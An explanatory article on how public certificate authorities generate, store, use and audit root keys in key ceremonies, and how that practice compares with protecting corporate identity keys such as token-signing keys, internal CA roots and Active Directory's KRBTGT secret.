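# Public Certificate Authority Key Ceremonies as a Benchmark for Holding Corporate Identity Keys

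## What is an identity root?

A key ceremony is a scripted, recorded session in which several people together generate, use, back up or destroy an important cryptographic key. Public certificate authorities (CAs) issue the certificates that let a web browser check that it has reached the right site. They hold key ceremonies for their root keys, the keys at the top of their systems. A public CA keeps its root key in tamper-resistant hardware with no network connection and uses it only for planned tasks, and outside auditors check that it follows these rules.

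Companies rely on keys of similar power for their own logins. When an employee opens the payroll system or the source-code store, the service usually accepts a signed statement from the company's login system as proof of who they are, so anyone who can produce that signature can pass for any employee. An identity root is a key or credential whose holder could make an organisation's systems accept a false identity. Companies usually handle theirs far less formally than a CA handles its root key. At a lab that trains frontier AI models, the login system also controls access to the model weights, so the lab has a practical reason to ask how much of the CAs' practice it should copy.

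### Signatures, certificates and chains

A digital signature begins with a key pair, two mathematically linked values. The owner keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who wants it. To sign a document, software feeds the document and the private key into a signing algorithm, which returns a short string of data called the signature. Anyone with the public key can then run a checking algorithm on the document and the signature. The check succeeds only if the matching private key was used to sign exactly that document, so changing a single character makes it fail. A successful check ties the document to the key, but it does not show that the document is true or that the rightful owner was the one using the key.

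A public key is also useless to a stranger who cannot tell whose it is. The CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements*, the rulebook that CAs and browser makers write together, defines a certificate as a signed file that ties a public key to an identity. For a website, the identity is a domain name. The CA checks that the applicant controls the domain, then signs a file containing the name, the site's public key and the certificate's start and expiry dates.

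The browser then needs the CA's public key, which it finds in another certificate signed by a higher CA, and so on up to a root certificate. The root CA signs its own certificate, so that signature is not evidence that the certificate is genuine. Browsers trust root certificates only because the makers of browsers and operating systems include a list of them in their products.

Let's Encrypt, a large non-profit CA, has used a chain of three certificates: the website's, one for an issuing CA named E5 or E6 (Let's Encrypt calls these CAs intermediates), and one for a root named ISRG Root X2. When a browser visits such a site, the server sends its own certificate and the intermediate's. The browser checks the signature on the site's certificate with the intermediate's public key, and the signature on the intermediate's certificate with the root's public key, which it already has. It also checks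 that the site's name matches its certificate and that the certificates are within their validity dates. Because anyone can download and copy the site's certificate, the server also signs fresh data from the connection to prove that it holds the site's private key.

The issuing CA, the middle link in the chain, exists so that the root can stay idle. It is online and signs all day, partly because website certificates now expire quickly. The Forum has capped their lifetime at 200 days since March 2026, and the cap falls to 47 days in March 2029. The root does little beyond certifying new issuing CAs and occasionally signing a list of any it has revoked. Let's Encrypt went further for a time, according to its *Chains of Trust*, and used a separate key to sign status messages about its intermediates so that the root could remain offline. One ceremony can create keys for years of use. *New "Generation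 Y" Hierarchy of Root and Intermediate Certificates* (Gable, 2025) reports that Let's Encrypt generated two roots and six intermediates in a single ceremony in September 2025, and that one of those roots is valid for twenty years.

The layers also limit the damage from a theft. If someone steals an issuing CA's key, the root can revoke that CA and certify a replacement. No higher authority can revoke the root, so if its key is stolen, browser and operating-system makers have to remove the root from their lists of trusted CAs.

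### One login, step by step

A company's identity provider does a job much like an issuing CA's. It logs people or software in and issues signed statements, called tokens, about who they are. The service that accepts a token after checking it is the relying party. *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, describes the usual sequence in six steps, all of which happen when an employee opens an expenses application.

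The employee's browser requests a page from the application. The application stores no passwords, so it redirects the browser to the identity provider. The identity provider looks up its policy for that application, which might require something stronger than a password, and prompts the employee to log in.

With a password, the identity provider compares what the employee typed with a scrambled version it has stored, and probably asks for a second factor such as a code from a phone. With a passkey, the employee's laptop or phone holds a private key that it generated for this identity provider alone. The identity provider sends a random challenge, the device signs it after the employee gives a fingerprint or PIN, and the identity provider checks the signature with the public key it recorded at enrolment. A passkey is much harder to phish than a password. Either way, once the identity provider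 has verified the employee, the employee's own secret plays no further part.

The identity provider then composes a token and signs it with the token-signing key. According to Galluzzo and Regenscheid, a token must contain identifiers for the issuer, the user and the intended recipient (the "audience"); the time of issue; the period of validity; a unique serial value to stop anyone using the token twice; the time the user logged in; and a signature over the whole token, with a label showing which key made it. Older systems use a format called SAML and newer ones use OpenID Connect, but the contents are much the same.

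The browser carries the token to the expenses application, which checks the signature using the identity provider's public key, either fetched from a published web address or already stored. The application then confirms that the token comes from the expected issuer, names the application as its audience, is still within its period of validity, and has a serial value the application has not seen before. If these checks pass and the application's own rules allow the employee in, the page opens. Galluzzo and Regenscheid recommend that tokens last no more than an hour, after which the software fetches a new one, often without the employee noticing.

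The application's only evidence of how the employee logged in is the token, and in most designs it does not check with the identity provider. Someone who holds the signing key can therefore skip the first four steps, write any name into the user field and any time into the login field, sign the token and present it. Passwords, phone codes and passkeys do not prevent this, because they are checked before the token is signed. The intruders behind the SolarWinds compromise, an espionage campaign discovered in December 2020, used forged SAML tokens to bypass multifactor login.

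The company's login also depends on the public CAs. The application fetches the identity provider's public key over an ordinary HTTPS connection, and it uses a certificate from a public CA to verify that it has reached the identity provider's domain. An attacker who obtained a false certificate for that domain and intercepted the connection could substitute a different key.

### The identity roots a company may have

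The token-signing key is the obvious identity root, but most sizeable companies have several. The Forum counts a private key as compromised once an unauthorised person has learned its value or had access to it. Access matters here because an intruder who can make a key sign without copying it is, for as long as the access lasts, as dangerous as one who has copied it. Below, "thief" means either kind of intruder.

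A thief with the token-signing key could sign in as any employee to any service that trusts the identity provider. The thief's access depends on which tokens the relying parties accept, and they may accept more than the key's owner intended. In 2023 intruders stole a Microsoft signing key meant only for the company's commercial accounts and used it to sign tokens. Enterprise and government mail systems also accepted these tokens because of validation faults, and Galluzzo and Regenscheid put the loss from one agency at more than 60,000 emails.

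Many companies also run their own certificate authority, with an internal certificate root that their laptops and servers trust but public browsers do not. It certifies internal servers, company devices and, at some companies, the smartcards staff use to log in. A thief who stole the root's private key could impersonate any internal server, or any employee wherever staff log in with certificates.

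In many companies, the directory (the database of users, machines and permissions) is older than either. It is usually Microsoft's Active Directory, which CISA (2024), the US cybersecurity agency, calls the most widely used system of its kind in corporate networks. When a user logs in, the directory issues a ticket that it encrypts with the secret key of a special account, KRBTGT, and then accepts as proof of identity. This is the directory's master key, and a thief who had it could forge tickets for any user, including the most senior administrators. The forger chooses when these tickets expire, although Public Sector Network's *Two decades on, Active Directory requires a modern defence strategy* describes them as login tokens that never expire.

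These three thefts are common enough that the forgeries they allow have names. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Detecting and Mitigating Active Directory Compromises* (2024), written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, covers 17 techniques that those agencies have seen intruders use. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on detecting and mitigating Active Directory compromises* lists them. The list includes "golden SAML", a forgery made with the token-signing key; "golden certificate", made with the internal certificate root; and "golden ticket", made with the KRBTGT secret. Two other techniques on the list, DCSync and dumping the ntds.dit file, copy the directory's stored secrets, including KRBTGT's.

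Programs such as backup jobs and build servers also have to prove their identity to other services. They do this with a token for a "workload identity", which often comes from a separate issuer with its own signing key. Kubernetes, which is commonly used to run programs across many machines, signs such tokens for the programs in each cluster. A thief with one of these keys could pose as any program the issuer covers, including the one that deploys new code. No one is there to retype a password when something looks odd, so, as Galluzzo and Regenscheid point out, the receiving service has to judge by other signs, such as whether the request comes from a registered machine or an approved network.

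The last identity root is administrator access that allows someone to replace any of these keys. Someone with this access to the identity provider can log in as any user without stealing its signing key, either by adding a second key of their own or by setting an application to trust a different identity provider. The SolarWinds intruders took over administrator accounts on the servers that ran the victims' identity provider and used them to get the signing certificates. An administrator's passkey is therefore an identity root, as is the help desk's procedure for when the administrator loses it. An ordinary employee's password or passkey is not, because it gives only that person's access.

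Together, the entries in the inventory are only as secure as the least protected one. A directory administrator can usually take control of the server that runs an in-house identity provider and, from there, reach the token-signing key. A company therefore gains little by putting that key in excellent hardware if its directory administrators still log in with passwords.

### How far the likeness to a public root goes

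A corporate identity root resembles a public CA's root in two respects. Every identity in the system depends on a single key, and a forgery made with that key passes the same checks as a genuine credential because its signature is mathematically valid. In some designs, the relying party collects each token directly from the identity provider instead of from the user's browser, so a token that the provider never issued may stand out. But Galluzzo and Regenscheid note that in many actual thefts, the forgery could be discovered only by studying account activity and logs.

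The clearest difference between a public root and a token-signing key is how often each one signs. A public root signs a few times a year. A token-signing key signs whenever someone logs in or a token expires. A company of 5,000 people, each using ten applications through an eight-hour day on one-hour tokens, would need about 400,000 signatures a day, far too many to gather custodians in a locked room for each one. The lifetimes differ accordingly, with twenty years for a Let's Encrypt root and the 30 days to one year that Galluzzo and Regenscheid recommend for a token-signing key, depending on who runs it and how many customers share it. Whether an offline key could sit above the token-signing key, as a root sits above an issuing CA, is a separate design question.

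A public CA holds its own root, but a company that rents its identity provider as a cloud service generally leaves the signing key and its hardware with the supplier, and controls only the settings and the administrators who can change them. Those administrators are the one identity root on this list that the company can never hand over entirely.

The most consequential difference is outside enforcement. The Forum cannot compel a CA to do anything. *What are the Baseline Requirements?*, published by Sectigo, itself a CA, explains that each major browser maker sets conditions for the roots it trusts, including compliance with the Forum's rules, and that a CA whose roots a browser drops can no longer sell certificates that work there. No one has similar power over a company's identity keys. The Forum's rules expressly exclude certificate systems that enterprises run for internal purposes, and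 the draft revision that the CA/Browser Forum (2026) circulated in September keeps the exclusion. NIST's draft covers token-signing keys, but Galluzzo and Regenscheid wrote it for US federal agencies and their cloud suppliers, and even for them it is voluntary unless a policy or contract makes it binding.

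## What must a public certificate authority do with its root key?

A browser maker can drop any CA that ignores the CA/Browser Forum's rules, so public CAs treat those rules as binding. Two documents matter for the root key. The Baseline Requirements cover the issuing of website certificates and the keys behind them, and were at version 2.2.9, dated 6 August 2026, when the Forum circulated its September draft. The Network and Certificate System Security Requirements (the "network rules") cover the computers and networks that a CA uses. The CA/Browser Forum (2025) adopted their current version, 2.0.5, on 3 June 2025, and it took effect a month later. In both documents, "must" and "shall" mark duties, while "should" marks a recommendation that a CA may depart from for a good reason.

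The CA/Browser Forum revises the Baseline Requirements several times a year. Judging by the titles on its list of ballots, the changes that members voted on in autumn 2026 concerned domain-name checks, certificate contents and the wording on high-risk requests, and did not affect root keys.

### Making the key

Section 6.1.1.1 of the Baseline Requirements governs how a CA creates a root key. The CA must write a script beforehand and follow it. It must also either have a Qualified Auditor (an outside auditor who meets the Forum's conditions) witness the generation or record all of it on video. In either case, a Qualified Auditor must then issue a report giving an opinion on whether the CA followed its procedure and on the controls it used to keep the key pair intact and secret.

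The auditor does not have to attend the key ceremony in person. Video is cheaper and can be re-examined later, but it shows only what the camera was pointed at, whereas an auditor who is present can ask to see a serial number or the back of a machine.

The same duties apply when a root certifies an issuing CA that an unaffiliated company runs. They are weaker for issuing CAs that the root's owner or an affiliate runs, as the rules of the CA/Browser Forum compare:

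| Condition | Root key, or key of an unaffiliated company's issuing CA | Key of the root owner's or an affiliate's issuing CA |
|---|---|---|
| Written script | Must | Should |
| Auditor as witness, or full video | Must | Should |
| Auditor's report on the session | Must | No rule |
| Several people acting together, none knowing a whole secret | Must | Must |
| Physically secured place | Must | Must |
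| Log of the session | Must | Must |

The Forum's rule doesn't explain the difference. The likely reason is that a CA can use its root to revoke and replace a bad issuing CA, while only browser makers can deal with a bad root. A CA that makes both kinds of key in one session, as Let's Encrypt did in 2025, may well apply the strict procedure to both, since the people and equipment are already there.

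The fourth row combines multi-person control, which means that no one can carry out the operation alone, with split knowledge, which means that no one person ever holds a complete secret. For instance, the code that unlocks a backup may exist only as fragments on several smartcards in different people's safes.

The CA/Browser Forum requires at least two people for some operations but doesn't specify how many custodians a CA must have or how many must act together, such as two of three or four of seven. Its Baseline Requirements follow a standard outline for CA policies, and the section on k-of-n control of private keys is blank. The sections on activating, deactivating and destroying private keys are also blank, as are those on site construction, physical access and fire protection. The Forum says it leaves a section blank until it formally decides to make no rule there.

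Each CA fills these gaps in its certification practice statement, a document describing how it works, and auditors then check the CA partly against that statement. One weakness of this arrangement is that a CA that promises less has less to comply with. The statement is public, though, and browser makers read it when a CA applies to have a root included.

Even a well-run session can produce a bad key. The CA/Browser Forum's published minutes for 22 October 2026 record a discussion of a recent incident in which intermediate certificates contained weak ECDSA keys. The Baseline Requirements allow two signature methods, RSA and ECDSA. An ECDSA private key is a secret whole number *d*. The public key, written *dG*, is the point on a mathematical curve reached by adding a fixed starting point *G* to itself *d* times. On the smallest curve that the rules permit, *d* should be a random number of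 up to 78 digits, and no one knows a practical way to calculate *d* from *dG*.

If a faulty generator picks a small *d*, an attacker can find it without trying every value. Suppose *d* is below 2³², or about four billion. It can then be written as 65,536 × *a* + *b*, where *a* and *b* are both below 65,536. The attacker first makes a table of *bG* for every possible *b*, then subtracts 65,536 × *aG* from the public key for each *a* in turn and looks for the result in the table. A match gives *a* and *b*, and therefore *d*, after at most 65,536 subtractions instead of up to about four billion guesses.

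Aaron Gable of Let's Encrypt pointed out at the meeting that the validity check the rules recommend for these keys would not catch the fault, because a small *d* still gives a valid point on the curve. He also found that, although CAs must reject a website's key if it has any of several known weaknesses, the section on key generation has no matching list for keys a CA generates for itself or for another CA's key it is about to certify. Dimitris Zacharopoulos, who chaired the meeting, agreed to draft a ballot to close this gap.

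### Storing and copying it

A CA needs backups of its root key, since a key that exists in only one device is lost if that device fails. Because a backup can be stolen, CA/Browser Forum rules allow only people in designated trusted roles to back up, store or recover a CA's private key, under at least dual control and in a physically secured place. The CA must also check the identity and trustworthiness of every employee or contractor it brings into certificate management.

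The CA must protect the key with physical security, encryption or both whenever it is outside its approved hardware. The CA must also encrypt it with a cipher that, on current knowledge, will withstand attack for the rest of the key's life. For a root that is valid for twenty years, the CA has to predict whether the cipher will hold for that long.

The CA's disaster plan must provide for a second site that holds a secure device and the materials to activate it, such as smartcards. The CA must also test its recovery procedures every year. The test can reveal that custodians have left, cards have failed or people have forgotten their PINs, which would otherwise go unnoticed while the backup sits in a safe.

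### What the hardware certificate covers

A CA must protect its private key in a device validated to FIPS 140-2 Level 3, FIPS 140-3 Level 3, or Common Criteria EAL 4 or higher with requirements that cover the protection of private keys. FIPS 140-3, which replaced FIPS 140-2, is the US and Canadian standard for cryptographic modules, and Common Criteria is an international evaluation scheme. For FIPS validation, an accredited laboratory tests a particular version of a product, and a programme run jointly by NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security reviews the results and issues a certificate.

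The standard has four levels. At Level 1, the laboratory mainly checks that the module carries out approved algorithms correctly and tests itself for faults. A software library on an ordinary computer can pass because this level requires almost no physical protection. Level 2 adds seals or coatings that show whether someone has opened the device, and the module must establish the operator's role, such as administrator or user.

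A Level 3 module must identify the individual operator and erase its secrets if someone opens its cover. Keys may not pass in or out in readable form over an ordinary connection. FIPS 140-3 also adds a temperature and voltage check at this level, because attackers sometimes push a device outside its normal range to make it misbehave. A Level 4 module must detect penetration from any direction, erase its secrets in response, and require more than one kind of proof of identity from its operators.

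Level 3 makes sense as the minimum for a CA because it is the lowest level at which the module resists tampering, rather than only showing damage afterwards, and can identify individual custodians. Level 4 mostly helps against a skilled attacker who has the module on a workbench, and keeping it in a guarded vault already makes that attack difficult.

The laboratory tests only the device, not the organisation that owns it. It does not check who holds the smartcards, whether the module requires three of them or one, or whether someone left it activated over a weekend. Above all, it does not check what the key signs. A module at any security level is working as designed when it signs a false certificate for an operator with valid credentials. An intruder can exploit this without extracting the key, as happened at the Dutch CA DigiNotar in 2011. The module's validation certificate also covers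 only the hardware and firmware versions that the laboratory examined, in their approved configuration, so it may no longer apply after the owner installs an update.

NIST set 21 September 2026 as the date for moving the remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates to a historical list. The move does not alter the devices or undo any test they passed. It matters most to US federal agencies, which should not choose modules on that list for new systems but may keep them in existing ones if their own risk assessment supports it.

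The CA/Browser Forum's September draft of the CA rules still accepts FIPS 140-2 Level 3 as well as its successor. It requires a device that "has been validated" but does not require the validation certificate to still be active, so an older module appears to still qualify after September 2026. A strict auditor or browser maker could read the phrase differently. There is a case for leniency, because replacing the module means moving the root key into a new device, which is one of the riskier things a CA can do with the key.

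### Using it

A root CA may issue a certificate only when an authorised person deliberately gives it a direct command. This rule prevents software from triggering issuance automatically, as it routinely does at an issuing CA.

The Baseline Requirements require several people when a CA creates, backs up, stores or recovers a key, but only one authorised person ("an individual") for a signature. The storage rule normally brings more than one person into signing with an offline root, since its module or smartcards have to come out of a safe first. Whether three custodians must be present to sign still depends on the CA's own practice statement and how it has configured its hardware. Copying the public rules to the letter therefore does not ensure a quorum for every signature.

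The CA/Browser Forum also limits what a root may sign. A root may sign its own certificate and certificates for other CAs, for certain internal roles and devices of the CA, and for the service that reports whether a certificate is still valid. It may not sign certificates for websites. A root therefore signs few enough items each year that people can read each one before approving it.

Since March 2025 CAs have also had to lint each certificate, which means checking its content with a program before signing it. One accepted method is to sign the content with a dummy key that no public CA vouches for, then test the result. Linting matters more for a root than for an issuing CA because correcting a mistake in a certificate the root signed means reconvening everyone for another ceremony.

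A CA must still use its root key periodically, even if it keeps the key offline. A CA that certifies other CAs must publish a list of revoked certificates at least every twelve months, even if nothing has changed, and must publish a new one within 24 hours of recording a revocation. A root that has issuing CAs under it for twenty years will therefore need about twenty signatures for these lists alone. The duty to publish lists ends only when the certificates for the issuing CAs' keys have expired or been revoked, or when the CA has destroyed those keys.

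A root's owner must revoke an issuing CA's certificate within seven days of learning that an intruder has obtained the issuing CA's private key, or that the issuing CA has misused the certificate or broken the rules. In that time, the owner must reach enough custodians, open the safes, start the machine, sign a new revocation list and carry it out for publication. This limits how inaccessible a CA can sensibly make its root key. Custodians spread over three continents would be difficult to bribe or coerce together, but the CA might miss the deadline.

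Every website under a revoked issuing CA would also need a new certificate. CAs must have a mass revocation plan for that case, with measurable thresholds for starting it, named roles and up-to-date contact details for customers. They must rehearse the plan every year, and since December 2025 they have had to declare in their public practice statements that they do.

### Keeping it off the network, and keeping records

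The CA/Browser Forum's network rules require CAs to isolate their root systems. Version 1.4 required CAs to place these systems in a "High Security Zone" and keep them offline or air-gapped, while issuing systems needed at least a "Secure Zone". The current version defines "air-gapped" as physically and logically separated, disconnected and isolated from all other systems. A machine that is switched off but still plugged into the network is arguably offline, but it is not air-gapped, and turning it on could connect it.

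The CA/Browser Forum's rules also apply to disconnected roots, since the list of covered infrastructure includes root systems "Air-Gapped and otherwise". Every air-gapped design still leaves one path open, because people have to bring certificate requests in and take signed files out, usually on removable media that can also carry malicious software.

The Baseline Requirements also require a CA to record events including every generation, backup, storage, recovery, archiving and destruction of a CA key, and lifecycle events for its cryptographic devices. CAs must also log successful and failed access attempts, software installations, system crashes, and each entry to and exit from the CA's premises. Each record must include the date and time, a description of the event and, if a person made the entry, that person's identity.

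A CA must keep records of events in the key's life for at least two years after it destroys the key or the last CA certificate for that key ends, whichever comes later. If a CA created a root in 2025 with a twenty-year certificate, it must keep these records until at least 2047, unless the certificate ends sooner. It must keep records of security events, including door records, for only two years after the event. An investigator in 2040 could therefore learn when the CA restored the root from backup in 2026, but might find no record of who else was in the building that week. The CA/Browser Forum notes that a CA may keep records longer than the minimum for this reason.

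CAs also have to review who has access. Earlier versions of the network rules required them to review accounts every three months and to have a person look through the logs about once a month. A machine that is switched off most of the year has few accounts, so it is more useful to check whether the people who hold the cards, safe combinations and door passes still work there and still need them.

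### Who checks

The auditor's report on the generation session covers only that event. After that, a CA needs an audit every year under one of two schemes. CPA Canada runs WebTrust, which licenses accounting firms to examine CAs against its criteria. The European scheme uses accredited assessors and standards from ETSI, a telecommunications standards body. Under either scheme, the auditor checks whether the controls worked throughout a period of up to a year, and each period must begin where the last one ended.

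An auditor assessing a root depends heavily on records. CAs must make their logs available as proof of compliance and show the auditor their recovery, security and mass revocation plans on request. The auditor can compare the vault door log with the cryptographic module log, check both against the script of a signing session, and ask about a visit that matches no scheduled task. But the auditor tests samples, visits for a limited time and mostly sees what the CA has recorded. DigiNotar had passed an audit before intruders broke in. A good audit report is therefore stronger evidence that the CA handles its root carefully than that no capable intruder is inside its network today.

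The CA publishes the audit report and files it in the Common CA Database, which Mozilla runs and several other browser and operating-system makers share. Each report lists the digital fingerprints of the certificates it covers, so the browser makers' software can check for any CA certificate the auditor left out.

The root programs, through which these companies decide which roots to trust, have the power to punish CAs. Mozilla's policy makes the Forum's rules binding on the CAs in its program. In *Recent incidents regarding recording Baseline Requirements version* (2026), a discussion on Mozilla's policy mailing list, Gable quotes the policy's requirement that CAs conform to the "latest version", with the stress on *latest*. A CA therefore has to follow each ballot as it takes effect, even if it passed its last audit under an earlier edition.

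Google's program for Chrome adds its own conditions and enforces even small ones. From 15 June 2026, version 1.8 of its policy required each CA's published policy documents to state explicitly that the CA adheres to the policies of the root programs. Let's Encrypt had the change on its public task list but missed the date. In August an engineer with the username aaron reported the lapse on Mozilla's public bug tracker, under the title *Let's Encrypt: CPS missing root program attestation* (2026). The omission put no key at risk, but the CA still had to explain it where competitors and browser makers could read the explanation.

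CAs have good reason to take such reports seriously. In June 2024 Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust, a long-established CA, after a series of compliance failures and what Google considered inadequate responses to them, although nobody had stolen Entrust's root key. Mozilla and Apple took similar steps, and Entrust sold its public certificate business to Sectigo the following year. Chrome kept accepting certificates from before the cut-off date, so websites had time to change supplier. This makes the threat of removal more believable, because a browser maker can drop a large CA without breaking thousands of sites overnight.

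The root programs are also stricter than the Forum about age. Under the Baseline Requirements, a root certificate may run for roughly 8 to 25 years. A CA may also issue a new root certificate for an old key, with a new expiry date, so the expiry date puts no firm limit on how long the key stays in service. Chrome and Mozilla instead stop trusting a root for websites about fifteen years after its key was created, and both have adopted timetables for phasing out older roots. Under these rules, the twenty-year roots that Let's Encrypt created in 2025 will stop working for websites in Chrome and Firefox around 2040, some five years before they expire. Apple's program likewise requires yearly audits, and Apple reserves the right to remove a root at its own discretion.

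Mozilla's policy requires yearly audits from the time a CA generates a root key pair until Mozilla no longer trusts the key, even if the key has never signed anything. The audits start this early because a CA may leave a spare root in a safe for years before asking browsers to trust it, and auditors who first saw the key at that point could not establish who had handled it in the meantime.

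## What happens at a key ceremony?

Let's Encrypt held a key ceremony in Utah on 3 September 2025 that produced two roots, Root YE and Root YR, and six issuing CAs. The root certificates are valid until 2 September 2045. *Preview of Let's Encrypt's upcoming Root Ceremony* (Gable, 2025) set out the plan in July, which was to sign eleven certificates: one for each new root, six for the issuing CAs and three cross-signs. In a cross-sign, an older root signs a certificate for a newer root's public key, so that devices that trust only the older root will accept the newer one.

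Let's Encrypt publishes its ceremony software, and the accounting firm BDO USA watched the ceremony and reported on it. Audit reports and scripts from other organisations cover some of what BDO left out.

### The script

A ceremony script lists every action in order, with the person who performs it, the exact command, the expected output, and a space for the time and someone's initials. Staff write it beforehand so that nobody has to improvise while a root key is active. Anyone who adds an extra command has to do so in front of people following the script.

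Long commands are easy to mistype, so Let's Encrypt's *ceremony* program, which the CA publishes with its source code, takes a single configuration file instead. For a new root, the file gives the key's type, size and location in the hardware, and the name, dates and permitted uses to put in the certificate. Reviewers have only this file to check. *Ceremony monolith*, the developers' note on merging two older programs into this one, explains that staff could also test the file outside the secure room.

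Outsiders can run the rehearsal too, using the configuration files in Let's Encrypt's *ceremony demos*. The files work with a software imitation of the signing hardware, and Let's Encrypt describes them as nearly identical to those from its real ceremonies.

Gable posted the 2025 plan and draft certificates to Mozilla's policy mailing list almost seven weeks before the ceremony and asked readers to report any problems, however minor. Sándor Szőke of the Hungarian CA Microsec asked whether the rules required a field that the new roots lacked, and Gable replied that the rules only recommended it.

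Let's Encrypt also posted its announcement, *Preview of our upcoming Root Ceremony* (2025), on its own forum, where many of the replies were about names. Several people pointed out that "YE" is also what the rapper Kanye West now calls himself. One reader asked why the issuing CAs with RSA keys had only 2048 bits when those with ECDSA keys had a larger size than the minimum. In December 2026, after a warning from the US National Security Agency, Let's Encrypt announced in *Cryptographic Algorithm Plans and Recommendations* (2026) that it might raise the RSA keys to 3072 or 4096 bits.

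### The people and the room

The ceremony takes place in a locked room where everyone can see the same screen. Participants leave their phones outside, since a phone could film someone entering a PIN or give the offline computer a network connection. A camera films the table, and a log at the door records who enters and leaves.

*What Is a Key Ceremony, and Why Does It Matter?*, a guide from the security consultancy Encryption Consulting, divides the work among several people. The ceremony administrator is responsible for the script and calls each step. An operator runs the cryptographic module, usually called a hardware security module (HSM), under the administrator's direction. Custodians each hold one share of the quorum, the minimum number of people who must act together, and present it only when the script calls for it. Witnesses observe independently. Only the administrator may depart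 from the script, and only after pausing to write down why.

The rule against unscripted commands matters most when a command fails late in the day and the operator knows a fix. An operator who could type an unscripted command on their own authority could copy a key and claim to be fixing a problem. The outside auditor does not work for anyone else in the room, and so has less to lose than a staff witness by stopping the ceremony.

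The number of people at a key ceremony varies widely. The Italian CA Actalis had eight staff and one auditor at its ceremony in February 2025, according to Bureau Veritas' *Key Generation Ceremony Report for Actalis SpA* (2025). CCAT, a telescope project with a data centre at the University of Cologne, runs a CA for its own systems. CCAT's published script, the *Offline Root Ceremony Playbook*, requires two people, an operator and a witness.

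### Checking and preparing the hardware

An HSM usually arrives in a numbered, tamper-evident bag. The team compares the bag and serial numbers with a list that the supplier sent separately, inspects the seals, switches the device on, and compares its firmware version with the one on its validation certificate. These checks guard against someone swapping or altering the device on its way from the factory, but they are not conclusive, since an altered device could display a false version number. Some makers therefore install a key at the factory with which the device can sign a statement about itself, a signature that would be hard to produce with a counterfeit.

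CCAT uses two USB HSMs, one for the root and one for the issuing CA. The operator plugs them in one at a time, reads the serial number aloud from the screen and writes it on a sheet of paper. The witness confirms that the spoken number, the written number and a masking-tape label on the device all match. This mainly prevents mix-ups. If both devices are plugged in, some of the software acts on whichever one the computer detected first, and initialising the wrong one would erase its contents. The check would not detect a device that someone swapped before the team labelled it.

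The computer should be treated with as much suspicion as the HSM. For its ceremony on 29 April 2026, CCAT started the laptop from a copy of Ubuntu that ran only in memory, and used fixed versions of each program. Malware on the laptop's disk therefore could not start with the system, and the laptop's memory cleared when the team switched it off.

Initialising the HSM empties it, removing any key or account that an earlier handler left behind. The team then sets the administrators' credentials, turns on the approved operating mode, and fixes the rules on exporting keys and on how many custodians must act. Forgetting to change a default password at this stage could defeat the later safeguards. Starfield Technologies' *Root Key Generation Ceremony Report* covers the GoDaddy subsidiary's two-day session in Phoenix in August 2025. In it, the auditing firm Schellman lists separate written procedures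 for a first initialisation, a final initialisation, and setting up a partition, a reserved area inside the HSM. Starfield had last updated all three about four weeks earlier.

Rehearsing on a software imitation does not expose every quirk of the real device. CCAT's *Lessons learned* reports that the team named a device "ccat-root" and then found that another program displayed the name differently. A future operator expecting an exact match might stop the ceremony or pick the wrong device, so the team changed the script.

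### Splitting a secret among custodians

Once the rules are in place, the HSM issues the quorum cards by generating a secret, splitting it into shares and writing one share to each custodian's smartcard. Each custodian then chooses a PIN out of sight of the others, because anyone who set all the PINs would need only the cards to act alone.

HSM makers commonly divide a secret among custodians using a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. It avoids two problems with simply cutting the secret into pieces. If two custodians each held half of a 16-digit code, either could find the rest by trying 100 million combinations, whereas an outsider would face ten quadrillion. Losing one piece would also destroy the code.

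Suppose the secret is 9, and any three of five custodians should be able to restore it. All the arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by a prime number, here 23, so that 29 counts as 6. The HSM picks two random numbers between 0 and 22, say 6 and 2, and uses them with the secret to form a curve:

f(x) = 9 + 6x + 2x² (mod 23)

Each custodian receives the curve's height at their own number. Custodian 1 gets f(1) = 17, and custodians 2 to 5 get 6, 22, 19 and 20. The HSM then erases the two random numbers.

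Three points are enough to fix a curve of this type, and the secret is its height at x = 0. For custodians 1, 2 and 3, the algebra reduces to:

secret = 3 × f(1) − 3 × f(2) + f(3) = 51 − 18 + 22 = 55

Subtracting 23 twice leaves 9. Custodians 2, 3 and 4 need different multipliers and get 6 × 6 − 8 × 22 + 3 × 19 = −83. Adding 23 four times gives 9 again.

If custodians 1 and 2 conspire, they know 17 and 6, so by the formula the secret is 33 + f(3), which is the same as 10 + f(3). Custodian 3's share could be any number from 0 to 22, and each possibility gives a different secret. These secrets are all equally likely because the HSM chose its two numbers at random. The conspirators therefore know only that the secret lies between 0 and 22, and a faster computer would not help them.

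This depends on working with remainders. In ordinary arithmetic, custodian 1 could tell from a share of 17 that the secret was at most 17, because the HSM only adds to the secret.

For a quorum of *k*, the HSM picks *k* − 1 random numbers and uses powers of *x* up to *k* − 1. Any *k* shares determine the curve, while *k* − 1 shares leave every possible secret equally likely. The number of custodians, *n*, can range from *k* to one less than the prime. A real secret of 256 bits needs a prime of about 78 digits.

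The method has two limits. First, a wrong share produces a wrong answer without any warning. If custodian 3 presented 21 instead of 22, the result would be 8, so designers add a separate check on the result. Second, splitting the secret protects it only until the shares are combined. Whoever combines them has the whole secret, so custodians should combine them inside an HSM and not on a laptop.

### Activating a key and restoring a backup

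Some of the cards are used for activation, which means putting a key already inside an HSM into a state in which it will sign. The cards do not usually hold pieces of the root key. On some devices the shares combine into an unlocking code, while on others the HSM counts how many custodians have logged in. Either way, the custodians need that particular HSM in front of them, and the key locks again when they end the session.

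Restoring a backup requires a different secret, the key that decrypts the backup so that another HSM can load the root key. The restore cards combine to form this key. Three thieves with activation cards would still have to reach the HSM in its safe. With the restore cards and a copy of the encrypted backup, they could load the root key into their own compatible HSM and sign with it unobserved.

For this reason, a CA may keep its restore cards further apart than its activation cards and may require a different number of them. If too many activation cards are lost, the CA can usually load the backup into a new HSM and issue new cards, but if too many restore cards are lost, the root key will last only as long as the HSMs that already hold it. A description such as "three of five" is therefore incomplete unless the CA specifies which quorum it means.

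### Generating the key and reading out its hash

The operator then generates the root key. For an RSA key such as Root YR's, the HSM finds two very large random prime numbers. For an ECDSA key such as Root YE's, it picks one random number of up to 116 digits. In both cases, the HSM creates the private key internally and is set never to release it in readable form. If the team generated the key on the laptop and then loaded it into the HSM, a copy might remain on the laptop, and nobody could later prove there wasn't one.

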